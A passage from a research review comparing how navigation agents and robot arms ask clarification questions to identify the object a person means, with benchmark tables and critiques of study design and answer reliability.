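Zorzi and colleagues' QAsk-Nav reports two main scores. Its success rate is the share of correct decisions in an episode, and its finish rate is the share of episodes in which every decision was correct. The finish rate is more informative, because a program that rejected every picture would have a success rate of roughly 75% without ever finding the target.

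| Model | Correct decisions | Episodes finished | Questions per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.3% | 89.4% | 0.96 |
| Light-CoNav (7B) | 45.1% | 33.2% | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-VL (30B) | 32.1% | 27.6% | 0.12 |
| AIUTA | 30.3% | 19.9% | 1.15 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7B), untrained | 7.5% | 0.3% | 2.74 |

Zorzi and colleagues made Light-CoNav by applying supervised fine-tuning to the 7-billion-parameter model in the last row. They collected about 28,000 examples of reasoning, decisions and questions, most written by larger Gemini models. They used the training portion to teach the model first to judge whether a picture fitted a description, and then to ask when it was unsure. Fine-tuning greatly improved its decisions and cut the number of questions it asked by more than 90%. Before fine-tuning, the model asked the most questions but completed almost no tasks, so it evidently made poor use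 of the answers.

Before the last picture, the only possible mistake is to accept a look-alike, so Light-CoNav's 45% means that it often accepted one too early. This was most obvious when the description was just a category name such as "bed". Only 6% of its decisions were then correct, so it nearly always accepted the first bed it saw. Its navigation prompt includes an instruction to prefer asking when a description is very short, but training may have taught it something else. Any picture of a bed fits the description "bed", and a model trained to judge one picture at a time can easily miss that other beds would fit too.

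AIUTA got 42% of its decisions right with only the category name, but 20% with the fullest description. Light-CoNav improved to 68% with the fullest description. Its overall lead over AIUTA seems to come mainly from matching pictures to detailed descriptions, and it does much worse when clarification is most necessary.

Gemini 3 Flash can do both. It scored 96% for correct decisions when given the fullest description. If this was its best level and the six levels were equally common, its average implies that it finished over half of the episodes that gave only a category name. An agent that never asked could only guess which bed the user meant, so the answers must have helped. Zorzi and colleagues consider Gemini too large to run on a robot, but a robot with an internet connection could send it occasional pictures. Gemini averaged 13 seconds per episode, compared with 178 for AIUTA.

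### Why full navigation hides the difference

When the agents also had to find the objects, their scores were much lower and closer together. Zorzi and colleagues ran AIUTA and Light-CoNav on CoIN-Bench with new, more accurate descriptions of the targets. PSL and OVON are trained navigation agents that never ask questions. The last row is calculated from the average number of similar objects in each part of the benchmark.

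| Agent | Familiar kinds of object | Familiar kinds, called by synonyms | New kinds of object |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSL, never asks | 8.8% | 8.9% | 4.6% |
| OVON, never asks | 8.2% | 15.9% | 2.6% |
| AIUTA | 10.5% | 14.9% | 7.8% |
| Light-CoNav | 12.2% | 14.2% | 9.6% |
| Perfect walking, random choice | about 18% | about 14% | about 16% |

The agents that asked questions did best on new kinds of object, but successes were few. Out of 459 episodes, Light-CoNav succeeded in about 44, AIUTA in 36 and PSL in 21. On the synonyms, OVON beat AIUTA by about four episodes out of 359. OVON had been trained on many of the same kinds of object, and this part of the benchmark contains only three kinds, so its result is weak evidence of whether asking questions helps.

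The comparison may also favour the agents that asked. The scores for PSL and OVON are identical to those in the original CoIN-Bench study, which suggests that Zorzi and colleagues didn't rerun them with the new descriptions. This matters for PSL because it relies on a description, and human judges found problems in 53% of the old descriptions and 6% of the new ones. With the old descriptions, AIUTA scored 6.7% on new kinds of object and Light-CoNav 6.4%, so they would still have beaten PSL, but by less.

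A bigger problem is that no agent clearly did better than navigating perfectly to a randomly chosen candidate object. If an agent rarely reaches its target, even perfect questions can't raise its success rate much.

In two studies, roughly 70% of failures happened because the agent had never registered the right object. *ProCompNav* (Kwon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that collects several candidates before it asks about them. On the 831 CoIN-Bench episodes with familiar kinds of object, it failed 634 times, and in 436 of these (69%) the target was missing from its candidate list. *GG-Nav* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines 373 failures by another agent on VL-LN, a newer benchmark that also allows free dialogue. In 32% of them, the target never appeared on camera. In another 41%, it appeared only briefly, in frames that the agent didn't use.

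In 20% of the failures that Zhu and colleagues examined, the agent had detected the target, and sometimes confirmed it with the user, but stopped in the wrong place. These cases lower the success rate as much as walking to the wrong object does.

Kwon and colleagues' agent succeeded in 23.7% of episodes, but it was fairly good at finding out which object the user meant. In the 395 episodes where the target was on its list, it chose the target 261 times, or 66%. Choosing at random from a list of five would be right about 20% of the time. Perfect identification without better exploration would have added at most 134 successes, or 16 percentage points, so most of the agent's failures had another cause.

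### Better questions with the same exploration

The fairest way to test questions in full navigation is to keep the exploration the same and change only how the agent asks. Kwon and colleagues did this with ProCompNav. This agent normally explores until it has found five candidates, or until step 400 of 500, and writes a description of each from several views. It then picks the two most similar candidates and looks for a feature that they share and the rest lack. The user says whether the target has that feature, and the agent removes the candidates that don't fit the answer.

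In one episode, the user asks for "the dresser" and the agent finds five. The agent asks, "Is there a red box nearby?", and the user's "yes" rules out three. It then asks, "Is there a TV on top?", and the answer identifies the target. With five equally likely candidates, asking about a feature that two of them share gives 0.97 bits of information on average, while asking about a feature that only one has gives 0.72. ProCompNav doesn't calculate information gain, but its method tends to produce fairly even splits.

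The table compares different ways of asking questions, each used after the same kind of exploration. An episode counted as a success if the agent stopped within one metre of the target, a looser limit than the 25 centimetres in the earlier studies. The number of questions is an average over only those episodes in which the agent asked at least one.

| How the agent chose its questions | Success rate | Questions |
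|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions based only on the category | 14.1% | 3.0 |
| An open question about each candidate | 17.5% | 4.1 |
| Yes-or-no questions, each based on one candidate | 19.6% | 2.7 |
| Yes-or-no questions that compare candidates | 23.7% | 2.2 |

Comparing the candidates raised success by almost 10 points over asking without looking at them, with fewer questions. This is good evidence that the content of the questions matters, even though poor exploration limits the possible gain. It also suggests a weakness in AIUTA, which compares each object with the user's answers but not with the other objects. If the user says that the cabinet is in a bathroom, AIUTA may accept the first bathroom cabinet it sees. AIUTA succeeded in 10.5% of these episodes when Kwon and colleagues ran it.

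An agent can ask a good question and still rule out the right object if it has described that object wrongly. ProCompNav discarded the target in 134 episodes. In just over half of these, the written description either wrongly included the feature the agent asked about or left it out.

People also seem to like short questions. Kwon and colleagues had 20 people answer questions taken from the agents' logs, and all 20 preferred yes-or-no questions to open ones. They typically took 2.7 seconds to answer a yes-or-no question and 9.3 seconds for an open one. But each person answered 27 open questions and only 13 yes-or-no questions, so some of the preference may have been for a shorter conversation.

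### When the user can also give directions

In VL-LN, the program that plays the user has access to the target's appearance, its location and the layout of the home, so an agent can ask both which object to look for and how to get there. *SAIN* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats uncertainty about the target and uncertainty about the route separately. Its agent keeps the user's description of the target, marks recommended routes on its map, and labels each candidate as confirmed, rejected or undecided. It succeeded in 25.4% of episodes, compared with 20.2% for the best earlier agent that used dialogue.

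One of their examples shows that the two kinds of help are hard to separate. The agent first asks what the washing machine looks like, and the user replies that it is a white-grey front-loading machine in the storage room. The agent asked only about appearance, but the answer also tells it where to search.

Zhu and colleagues improved results on VL-LN mainly by changing how the agent looks around. Their agent examines every camera frame between decisions, records where each candidate appears and stores the user's answer with the image it refers to. They report a success rate 16.6% higher than the best competing method on VL-LN and 5.3% higher on CoIN-Bench. The training data followed a simple rule of asking whenever a new candidate came into view. Better memory and more accurate stopping probably account for more of the gain than better questions do.

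*Ask When It Pays* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured the benefit of dialogue more directly. Its agent, TANDEM, can ask about the target's appearance, the room it is in, the route, or whether an object in view is the right one. It stopped within 1.5 metres of the target in 35.3% of 500 episodes, compared with 20.0% when it asked no questions but had a full description of the target from the start.

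This 15-point gain is large, but nearly two-thirds of TANDEM's questions were about the room or the route. It averaged 3.6 questions per episode: 1.0 about the room, 1.3 about the route, only 0.2 about appearance and 1.1 asking for confirmation. On hard episodes, confirmation questions rose to 2.6, so TANDEM was partly going from one candidate to the next and asking about each. No version of TANDEM had only its route questions removed, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from identifying the referent. *VLNVerse* (2025) likewise found that dialogue greatly improved success, but its agent could also get navigation advice.

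Zhao and colleagues tried to account for the different amounts of help by giving each kind of question a penalty: 0.182 for appearance, 0.162 for the room, 0.240 for the route and 0.103 for confirmation. An agent that succeeds scores e^(−W), where W is the sum of its penalties, and an agent that fails scores 0. Asking one room, one route and one confirmation question would reduce the score for a success from 1 to 0.60. On this measure, TANDEM scored 21.4 out of 100 with questions. Without questions there are no penalties, so its score should equal its success rate, 20.0. (Zhao and colleagues list 14.2, which doesn't fit their formula.) With these penalties, asking questions raised the score by only about 1.4 points.

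These penalties reflect how informative each kind of cue tends to be in human navigation instructions, not how much the question bothers the user. They make sense for measuring how independently an agent can navigate, but they would be a poor way to train a household robot because they would penalize more helpful questions more heavily, even if the person could answer in two words.

The same experiments show that agents can ask far more questions than they need to. When Zhao and colleagues let another agent, GTA, ask freely, it asked 8.3 questions per episode and succeeded 26.7% of the time. When they showed it the costs and limited its questions, it asked fewer than half as many (3.4 per episode) and still succeeded 26.0% of the time.

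## Robots in real scenes, with people answering

In simulated navigation, agents usually failed because they never found the object. A robot arm at a table usually has the candidate objects in front of it, so trials with such robots test the conversation more directly. A person can also answer the robot's questions in these trials, although the trials are usually few.

### INGRESS and questions about particular objects

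Shridhar and Hsu (2018), in *Interactive Visual Grounding of Referring Expressions for Human-Robot Interaction*, built INGRESS, a robot arm that picks up household objects on spoken request. To find candidates, it generates a description of each object in view and checks how well the person's words fit. If several objects fit, a second neural network does the same for pairs of objects, so the robot can interpret phrases like "the cup to the left of the book".

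If more than one candidate remains, the robot points at one and uses its own description of it to ask a question, such as "Do you mean this red cup?" If that description is too similar to those of the other candidates, the robot describes the object's position instead. The person can answer yes or no, or give a correction such as "No, the cup on the left". The robot then compares the correction with the remaining candidates.

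Sixteen people each tried this in ten scenes. Half used INGRESS, and the rest used a robot that pointed at one candidate after another and asked, "Do you mean this object?" INGRESS needed 1.16 questions on average and the pointing robot needed 1.91, and every trial ended with the right object.

The comparison probably exaggerates the value of descriptive questions, because the two groups also had different ways of answering. INGRESS users could correct the robot in their own words, while the others could say only yes or no. The researchers also had each participant choose an object other than the one the robot had first asked about, so the first guess was always wrong. With three candidates, the average in the study, an answer of just "no" leaves two, and the robot has to ask again however it words the question. A correction such as "No, the blue one" would have identified the object after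 either kind of question.

About 79% of participants' corrections mirrored the wording of the robot's question. For example, "Do you mean this apple on the bottom right?" might lead to "No, the apple on the top left." A few people said they would not otherwise have used phrases like "top left". A robot can evidently steer people towards words it can process, much as Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's students settled on shared descriptions.

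INGRESS was less helpful when objects were identical. Yi, Kim and Chernova (2022), in *Incremental Object Grounding Using Scene Graphs*, criticize it for just pointing at such objects one by one. Their program looks for a nearby object that sets each candidate apart, as in "white plate near the black cat". They tested it on 15 photographs, without a robot.

### Clutter and unfamiliar objects

INGRESS also needs a clear view of the objects. *INVIGORATE* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2021) extended the approach to piles in which objects hide or block one another. Its robot allows for errors in its object detector and estimates how likely each object is to be the target. It then chooses whether to ask a question, grasp an object or clear things away to look underneath. The robot is penalized 2 points for a question and 10 for a wrong grasp, so with two candidates it should ask unless it is at least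 80% sure. KnowNo instead sets its threshold from an acceptable failure rate. In 100 test cases, INVIGORATE's robot retrieved the right object 83% of the time and asked 0.65 questions on average, while a simpler system that never asked succeeded 68% of the time. Without questions, INVIGORATE's success fell by about 17%, roughly to the level of the simpler system. However, the experimenter gave all the answers, and nearly always said just yes or no. The robot could also fail to ask when it needed to. In one case, a person wanted a partly hidden black remote control, but the robot took a white one without asking because it had given the black one a very low probability.

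Later systems handled a wider range of questions and objects. *Interactive Robotic Grasping with Attribute-Guided Disambiguation* (2022) describes a robot that asks about an attribute chosen to separate the remaining candidates. SeeAsk, the system in *Towards Open-World Interactive Disambiguation for Robotic Grasping* (2023), uses large pretrained vision-language models to handle objects and words outside a fixed list. It combines them with a conventional decision procedure and still fits its questions into templates.

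### From templates to free conversation

A robot that fills in templates can ask only what its designers planned for. To train models that ask more flexibly, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023) had 230 people chat in pairs about 21,000 photographs for *InViG*. One person mentioned an object, and the other asked questions until they could mark it. The person asking tended to start with an open question like "Which one?", which usually got a location in reply, and then ask for confirmation.

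The researchers trained models on these conversations and used the models to generate another 500,000, which ChatGPT reworded for variety. InViG therefore covers about 520,000 images, but only around 4% of its dialogues are between people. A baseline system found the right object 35.6% of the time when trained only on the human dialogues and 45.6% when also trained on the generated ones. Another model took the person's role in both tests.

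Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a single network, TiO, to ask questions, answer them and choose the object in *Towards Unified Interactive Visual Grounding in The Wild*. The table shows how often three systems found the right object in InViG photographs, depending on which model answered. The second figure for X-VLM is calculated from the gains the paper reports.

| System asking and choosing | X-VLM answers | TiO answers |
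|---|---|---|
| ViLBERT | 35.3% | 51.8% |
| X-VLM | 40.1% | 61.1% |
| TiO | 46.1% | 78.1% |

All three did much better when TiO answered, so better answers account for much of the 78.1%. TiO also gained more than the other two, perhaps because the answers came from a copy of itself. In the guessing games, AQM likewise did worse when its model of the answerer was trained on different data from the answerer itself.

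TiO also worked well when people answered its questions. In a test with ten volunteers and 150 difficult pictures, it found the right object 76.0% of the time in complex scenes, 70.6% in pictures involving people and 80.0% when the instructions used varied language. On a robot arm, it identified the right object in 13 of 15 trials and grasped it in 11, while SeeAsk identified it in 7 of 15. If the two systems were equally good at identification, a gap at least this large would still arise by chance about one time in twenty.

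### Using attention to decide when to ask

Every InViG dialogue contains at least one question. Abrini and Chetouani (2026) point out in *CLUE* that a model trained on these dialogues will therefore ask even when the request is clear. Their system adds a separate test for ambiguity that uses the model's *attention*, the weights that determine how much each part of the picture influences the processing of each word.

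In a picture with two apples, "detect the apple" produces high weights on both, while "detect the red apple" does so on only one. CLUE averages the weights for the words of the request into a map of the picture. A small neural network, trained on about 4,000 pairs of images and instructions, uses the map to classify the request as ambiguous or not.

The table compares this detector with others that answer yes or no in words. The real photographs were new to all of them, and half of the requests were clear. The last column is calculated from precision and recall.

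| Detector | F1, test set similar to training | F1, real photographs | Clear requests flagged, real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, untrained | 0.655 | 0.667 | 100% |
| Answers in words, one layer trained | 0.683 | 0.713 | 46% |
| Attention map, one layer trained | 0.846 | 0.765 | 41% |
| Answers in words, new command, all layers trained | 0.907 | 0.836 | 23% |

The attention map helped when the training was otherwise the same, but the most accurate detector didn't use it. Abrini and Chetouani prefer the map because it also shows where the competing objects are. That would be useful for writing a question, although they trained CLUE's question-writing component separately. A robot that relied on the map would ask for clarification on about two-fifths of clear requests like those in the photographs.

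CLUE's dialogue model marked the right object in 75.7% of cases, compared with 71.2% for a version of TiO trained only on InViG. The comparison favours CLUE because it started from a model that had already learned to detect objects. Without that earlier training, CLUE scored 63.2%. TiO had reached 77.1% with its full training data. More importantly, the models received complete human conversations, so these scores don't measure how well CLUE asks questions. Abrini and Chetouani didn't test it on a robot or with users.

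### Turning the answer into movement

*Ask-to-Clarify* joins a dialogue model to one that controls a robot arm directly. In the first stage of training, a VLM with 2 billion parameters learns from 1,150 synthetic dialogues to produce a signal that marks a request as ambiguous, followed by a question. Once the request is clear, the VLM restates the instruction precisely and signals the robot to act or to refuse, for instance because the object is missing.

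In the second stage, the researchers freeze the VLM and train the movement model, along with a component that connects the two, on 410 demonstrations in which a person controlled the arm remotely. When they kept training even part of the VLM on movements, it lost the ability to clarify requests, and the robot failed every task.

The robot attempted 11 tasks, with 20 trials of each. In each task, it had to put one of three fruits on a plate, pour from one of three cups, stack two blocks in the right order or drop one of three cubes through a slot. Some of the comparison systems couldn't ask questions but received the clarified instruction from the start.

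| System | Instruction it received | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ask-to-Clarify | Ambiguous | 82.7% |
| 72-billion-parameter VLM that asks, with π0 moving the arm | Ambiguous | 78.2% |
| The same VLM with ready-made movements | Ambiguous | 8.6% |
| π0 | Clarified | 79.1% |
| π0-FAST | Clarified | 39.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Clarified | 20.5% |

The results therefore don't compare asking with guessing. A robot that guessed would pick the right option in 36% of trials and, if it then moved as reliably as π0, complete about 29%. Ask-to-Clarify and π0 differ by 8 trials out of 220, which could easily be chance. Having to ask lowered Ask-to-Clarify's success rate very little, since it did about as well when it was given the clarified instruction directly.

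The experiment also tests whether a robot that understands an answer then reaches for the right object. All three fruit tasks begin with the same request, "Put the fruit on the plate", so the robot can succeed reliably only if the answer changes its movements. It succeeded in 93% of those trials. OpenVLA-OFT would probably have gained little from asking. The researchers found that, for a given view of the table, its internal representations of different instructions became almost indistinguishable. When they replaced their own connecting component with simple averaging, the representations also became almost indistinguishable, and the robot never succeeded.

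Every task began with an ambiguous instruction, so the scores, like those from Yeke and colleagues' benchmark, can't show whether the robot tends to ask unnecessary questions. The synthetic dialogues covered the same four types of task and used images from the movement demonstrations, so it is unclear how well the robot would ask about objects and choices it had not practised.

### Looking again instead of asking

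Sometimes the robot can find the missing information itself. Liu and Yang mounted a camera on a robot's arm and had a VLM repeatedly decide whether to move the camera, ask a question or commit to an object. They compared this with two methods adapted from SeeAsk, neither of which moved the camera before choosing. One asked about its preferred candidate, and the other offered a choice based on visible attributes. They also compared it with a method that chose from the first view without asking.

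Each method had one trial in each of nine scenes, for 36 trials in total. The table shows how many scenes each method got right.

| What was missing | Scenes | Looking and asking | Each asking-only method | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden or unreadable detail | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Which medicine the person wanted | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| An object outside the first view | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In the five scenes where a detail was hidden or unreadable, looking spared the person a question but did not improve the result. The methods that asked needed one question each, while the robot that could look moved its camera between 1 and 16 times. It took 16 views to work out which of two books was the first volume, and many people would probably rather answer a question than wait for that.

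The asking methods failed only in the two scenes where a medicine box was out of view. In one scene, both methods asked about the boxes they could see, and the user accepted a wrong one each time, once by saying yes to the garbled question "Do you mean the black object that is a white medicine box?" In the other, both methods picked a visible box without asking. An open question might have prompted the user to say where the right box was, but the robots still could not have looked there before choosing.

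Looking also made the robot's questions easier to understand. After reading the packages, the robot could ask about medicines by name, while the other methods asked about features like "a colorful pattern". When one user replied with the medicine's name, the method that checks one candidate at a time just repeated its question about the pattern.

The scoring was lenient in the medicine scenes because the user's reply defined the correct answer. In one trial the user asked for something to treat stomach and intestinal problems, and two of the three boxes, a probiotic and a digestive aid, arguably fit that request.

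The whole advantage over asking comes from two scenes, which the researchers designed to require a wider search. Because they didn't repeat the trials, the experiment can't show how reliably the robot would succeed in those scenes. It also doesn't measure how often a household robot would face them. The experiment is better evidence that the two kinds of missing information need different remedies.

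### Pointing at things the robot can't see

A person may also say "Bring me that" from behind the robot. In *Take That for Me*, Oyama, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025) developed a robot that first explores a room and maps its objects. When someone speaks, the robot uses microphones to find the direction of the voice and turns to face the person. It then estimates where they are pointing by extending a line from their eyes through their wrist.

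The robot combines this with the words of the request, including the Japanese demonstrative, which indicates whether the object is near the speaker, near the listener or far from both. It passes the five most likely objects to GPT-4o, which either picks one or asks a single question. Oyama and colleagues tested it on 90 instructions in a room with 114 mapped objects, using recordings of people speaking and pointing. A person standing in the robot's place did the same task.

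| Instruction | Robot, no question | Robot, may ask one | Person, no question | Person, may ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bring me that stuffed pig" | 53% | 63% | 97% | 100% |
| "Bring me that doll" | 40% | 60% | 93% | 100% |
| "Bring me that" | 13% | 37% | 67% | 93% |
| All | 36% | 53% | 86% | 98% |

Questions helped both the robot and the person most when the instruction contained the least information. But a person who couldn't ask questions still did far better than the robot did when it asked them. Oyama and colleagues suggest that people may also have noticed where the speaker was looking.

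The robot's questions were another weakness. When it couldn't identify the object, it repeatedly asked, "What is the object used for?", which doesn't help distinguish between two cups. For instructions like "Bring me that", the right object was also among its five most likely candidates only 47% of the time before it asked anything, so a question meant to distinguish between those five would often have had no correct answer.

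### Interruptions, delays and different answerers

People can notice flaws in a conversation that a success rate doesn't measure. In *SInViG*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) improved TiO by having it generate both sides of conversations about millions of images. They kept the conversations that led to the right object, had a language model enrich or simplify them, and trained the system on the results. Volunteers who didn't know which version they were using preferred the final one, produced after two rounds of this process. They said it usually asked fewer questions and that its questions were more informative.

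In the automatic test, where SInViG both asked and answered the questions, its success rose from 73.6% to 80.9%. Replacing only the original answerer with the final one raised success to 78.5%, so about two-thirds of the gain came from better answers. A household robot would not benefit from that part of the gain, because a person would be answering.

Delays also make questions more burdensome. SInViG took 0.41 seconds to respond on average, compared with 9.22 for GPT-4 Vision and 13.72 for Gemini Pro. Those models are old, but the trade-off between speed and quality remains, as the larger ones conversed better than SInViG. Waiting ten seconds for a question may take the person longer than correcting a wrong guess.

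Seven volunteers also used SInViG with a robot arm in 23 scenes, and the robot grasped the right object in about 82% of the 161 trials. This can't be compared directly with the 83% for INVIGORATE, because in that study an experimenter answered the questions and removed objects by hand when a grasp failed. Most of these studies use their own objects, requests and people to answer questions.

SInViG and TiO are an exception, since volunteers tested both on the same 150 pictures. SInViG succeeded 74% of the time, 6 points more than the baseline in the same trials. TiO's three scores average 75.5%, but a different group of volunteers tested it, and a difference of a few points could come from the people answering.

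## Robustness: dialogue against single-pass prediction, and answers that are wrong

In most of the experiments that compared dialogue with single-pass prediction, agents found the right object more often when they could ask. This does not by itself show better grounding, because an answer gives the agent information that a single-pass system never had. With four equally likely cups, a robot that has perfect vision but cannot ask will be right a quarter of the time, while a robot that asks "Which one?" and gets a clear reply can always be right, even if it is no better at grounding.

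### What a fair comparison needs

Dialogue's built-in advantage can be very large. In the household task of Ramrakhya and colleagues, the agent that asked questions succeeded 89.8% of the time in new scenes, compared with 37.3% for a baseline that chose an object at random and moved perfectly. Since the requests contained no clue about which object was meant, most of this 52-point difference comes from being told, although the agent also needed some skill to get the answer and use it.

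One way to remove this advantage is to write the user's answer into the request and give it to a system that can't ask. *Ask-to-Clarify* did this with robot arms. Its own robot did about as well with an ambiguous request and a conversation as with a clarified instruction. This is a good result for dialogue because the robot also had to work out what to ask.

A baseline that asks random questions shows whether the agent chooses its questions well. In the household tasks of Gao and colleagues, random questions produced well over half of the improvement.

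Researchers can also withhold the answers or swap them with answers from other episodes, to check whether the agent uses them. Swapped answers should reduce success to the level of guessing or below. Suppose a robot is 85% sure which of two cups a person wants. It will be right 85% of the time if it acts without asking, but only half the time if it follows a randomly chosen answer. The test would also reveal a robot that trusts answers too much.

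The system that doesn't ask questions should get as much training as the one that does. Otherwise, the system that asks may score higher because its extra training made it better at finding or handling objects.

The table lists the main comparisons between asking and not asking.

| Study | Result without and with questions | Control | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khebour and Krishnaswamy | 79.2%, 99.0% | Same candidate list | Script, always right |
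| Jian and colleagues | 31.6, 37.9 out of 100 | Caption instead of dialogue: 33.3 | GPT-4, yes or no |
| Testoni and Fernández | 76.9%, 87.3% of sizes right | Same number of questions at random moments | Program, always right |
| Gao and colleagues | 18.3%, 33.6% | Random questions: 27.9–29.5% | Program |
| Ramrakhya and colleagues | 33.7%, 89.8% | Silent agent with the same training | Language model, yes or no |
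| Zhao and colleagues | 20.0%, 35.3% | Full description from the start | Simulated user |
| Zorzi and colleagues, new kinds of object | 4.6%, 9.6% | None, as the agents differ in design | VLM |
| INVIGORATE | About 68%, 83% | Same robot without questions | Experimenter |
| Liu and Yang | 2 of 9, 7 of 9 scenes | Same first view | Person |

The sizes of the gains can't be compared across studies because they depend on how often the requests were ambiguous. Across all episodes, most of which had clear requests, Khebour and Krishnaswamy's trained agent was 20 percentage points more accurate than one that never asked for clarification. On the 782 ambiguous episodes alone, it was 97% accurate, compared with 34% for the agent that never asked, a gain about three times as large.

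The controls also test different explanations for the gain. Jian and colleagues used a caption to test whether extra words about the picture explain it, while Ramrakhya and colleagues used a silent agent to test whether training does. None of the studies in the table reports a test with swapped answers. Gao and colleagues came closest by leaving half of the questions about location unanswered, but their agent could ask about other things instead.

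### When the answer is wrong

False answers were common in the *GuessWhat?!* experiments, where the answerer program disagreed with people's answers on 21.5% of the questions people had asked. A program that always answered "no" would have disagreed on 50.9%, and one given the question but not the target disagreed on 41.2%. If errors occurred independently at a rate of 21.5%, only 30% of five-question dialogues and 14% of eight-question dialogues would be free of errors. Trained questioners tend to avoid questions that the answerer gets wrong, but many of the dialogues behind the published success rates probably still contain at least one false answer.

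A natural defence is to check a conclusion before acting on it. *Looking for Confirmations* (Testoni and Bernardi, 2021) presents Confirm-it, a questioner that does this throughout the game. At each turn, Confirm-it generates three possible questions. A built-in copy of the answerer predicts the reply to each, assuming that the target is the object Confirm-it currently ranks as most likely. Confirm-it then asks the question whose predicted reply would give that object the highest probability. If the dog ranks highest, for instance, it may ask "Is it a dog?"

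With five questions, Confirm-it won 51.4% of games. The same questioner won 47.0% when it asked the question it assigned the highest probability, and 46.3% when it picked one of its three candidate questions at random. The comparison is fairly clean because the trained networks were the same and only the method of choosing among their questions changed.

Confirm-it's dialogues also helped people identify the target. Ten volunteers read dialogues from games with fewer than seven objects and guessed the target. They were right 77.0% of the time with Confirm-it's dialogues and 70.8% with dialogues from the version that asked the most probable question. They were right 96% of the time with dialogues between people, but a person had also given the answers in those games, so better questions explain only part of the gap.

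It is less clear whether confirmation protects against false answers. Testoni and Bernardi didn't vary the answerer's error rate, and the improvement might come from staying on one topic. Confirm-it repeated a question in 30% of games, compared with 39% for the other version, and it mentioned objects that weren't in the picture slightly less often. When a reply contradicted its prediction, it switched to a different object 70% of the time. Testoni and Bernardi regard this as proper updating, but when the answerer is often wrong, keeping the original guess is sometimes better. The 70% figure doesn't show whether Confirm-it kept its guess in the right cases.

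A confirmation question may not improve a robot's accuracy if it has to choose right after the answer. Suppose a robot narrows down four equally likely cups with two yes-or-no questions, each of which splits the cups evenly, and each answer has a 20% chance of being wrong. It will pick the right cup 64% of the time. If it also asks, "So you mean the plain white one?" before choosing, and that answer is just as likely to be wrong, it will still be right 64% of the time. A "yes" raises the probability of that cup to 88%, but a "no" leaves it tied with two others, so the robot can't do better by switching.

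The confirmation is useful only if the robot can continue after a "no". If it then asks the first two questions again and weighs all five answers together, it will be right 78% of the time overall and ask 3.8 questions on average. Under the rewards in the earlier two-cup example, its expected reward is 0.17, compared with 0.08 for stopping after two questions.

To recover in this way, the robot has to keep considering cups that an earlier answer seemed to rule out. AQM can do this because an answer normally only lowers an object's probability. BACE and ProCompNav remove candidates permanently, so a single false answer can eliminate the right object. Khebour and Krishnaswamy acknowledge that they haven't tested their agents with users who are vague or wrong.

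### Distracted and mistaken users

People may also give useless answers. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this on their ambiguous written questions by having the simulated user answer one clarification question in five with a reply such as "I don't remember exactly." Their agent, REVOIR, plans its questions using a model of the user that doesn't include such replies.

When the agent decided when to stop, REVOIR still gave more accurate answers than the other methods. When the user decided, the result depended on the language model. With the smaller model, REVOIR was about as accurate as the best alternative but asked about half as many questions. With the larger one, it was the most accurate and needed the least input from the user. These comparisons show that REVOIR remained competitive when its model of the user was wrong, but not how much the distraction reduced its accuracy. The task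 was also fairly forgiving, because an agent can recognise "Just go with your best guess" as uninformative, whereas it may have no way to tell that an answer like "the blue one" is a mistake.

*Knowing When to Yield* (2026) studies users who are mistaken. Its text-based agents receive corrections that may be true or false, and its method, GAVA, can check a claim against the world or with the speaker before accepting it. The paper also cites work on visual question answering that found a trade-off between accepting wrong feedback and rejecting correct feedback.

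A robot has limited ability to catch wrong answers about which object a person means by checking its surroundings. If a person says her cup is in the cupboard, the robot can open the cupboard and look. But if she says "the white one" when she means the blue one, and both are on the counter, the robot can't see that she is wrong. It can detect this kind of mistake only if the answer fits no candidate or conflicts with something else she has said. Otherwise, it has to rely on her noticing, which is a reason to tell her which cup it has chosen before bringing it.

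The reliability of answers also depends partly on the questions. In Liu and Yang's trials, a garbled question led a user to accept the wrong medicine box. A simulation that makes a fixed share of answers wrong at random would not model this effect.

### Simulated answerers and people

A program trained with a simulated partner may learn to work well with that partner rather than with people. *Evaluating Visual Conversational Agents via Cooperative Human-AI Games* (Chattopadhyay, Yadav and colleagues, 2017) tested this with the game in which the target is a whole photograph. Crowdworkers asked the questions and a program answered, the reverse of a robot asking a person for clarification. In each game, a worker read a caption, asked nine questions and then clicked on similar photographs until they found the right one. The workers played 560 games, half with an answerer trained only on human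 dialogues and half with one also trained by reinforcement learning with a questioner program.

The table shows the average number of guesses needed, so lower is better.

| Who asked | Supervised answerer | Answerer with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 6.9 | 7.2 |
| Supervised program | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Program with reinforcement learning | 4.7 | 4.7 |

After both programs were trained with reinforcement learning, they needed 4.7 guesses instead of 5.6. People did slightly worse with the improved answerer, but the difference could easily be chance. They also rated the two answerers about equally for accuracy, fluency and understanding. Chattopadhyay and colleagues conclude that progress when programs work with each other doesn't seem to predict progress when they work with people.

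The table supports a narrower conclusion, though, because nearly all of the programs' improvement came from the questioner. Changing only the answerer saved 0.3 guesses with the supervised questioner and none with the other, so people had little to gain from the better answerer. The margin of error for the human games was about half a guess in either direction, too wide to detect a benefit of 0.3 guesses.

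The programs also needed fewer guesses than people, but they may have had an unfair advantage. Chattopadhyay and colleagues chose the other photographs at set distances around the right one, measured using numbers from an image-recognition network. The questioner program guesses by predicting a similar set of numbers, so a vague prediction near the middle of the group could lead it to the right photograph.

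The most relevant test for clarification would pair the trained questioner with a human answerer, which they leave to future work. Later results with other systems are somewhat encouraging. TiO did about as well when volunteers answered its questions as when a copy of itself did, but the pictures differed, so the similar scores don't prove that the two kinds of answerer are interchangeable.

Zorzi and colleagues made a closer comparison for QAsk-Nav, their test of questions about objects in photographs. They had people answer the questions in real time and compared the results with those from three VLMs in the same role. The share of correct decisions and the share of finished episodes were similar for every level of detail in the opening description. (Their account names Gemini 3 Flash as the questioner in one place and Light-CoNav in another. If people answered a different questioner from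 the VLMs, the comparison would be much less informative.)

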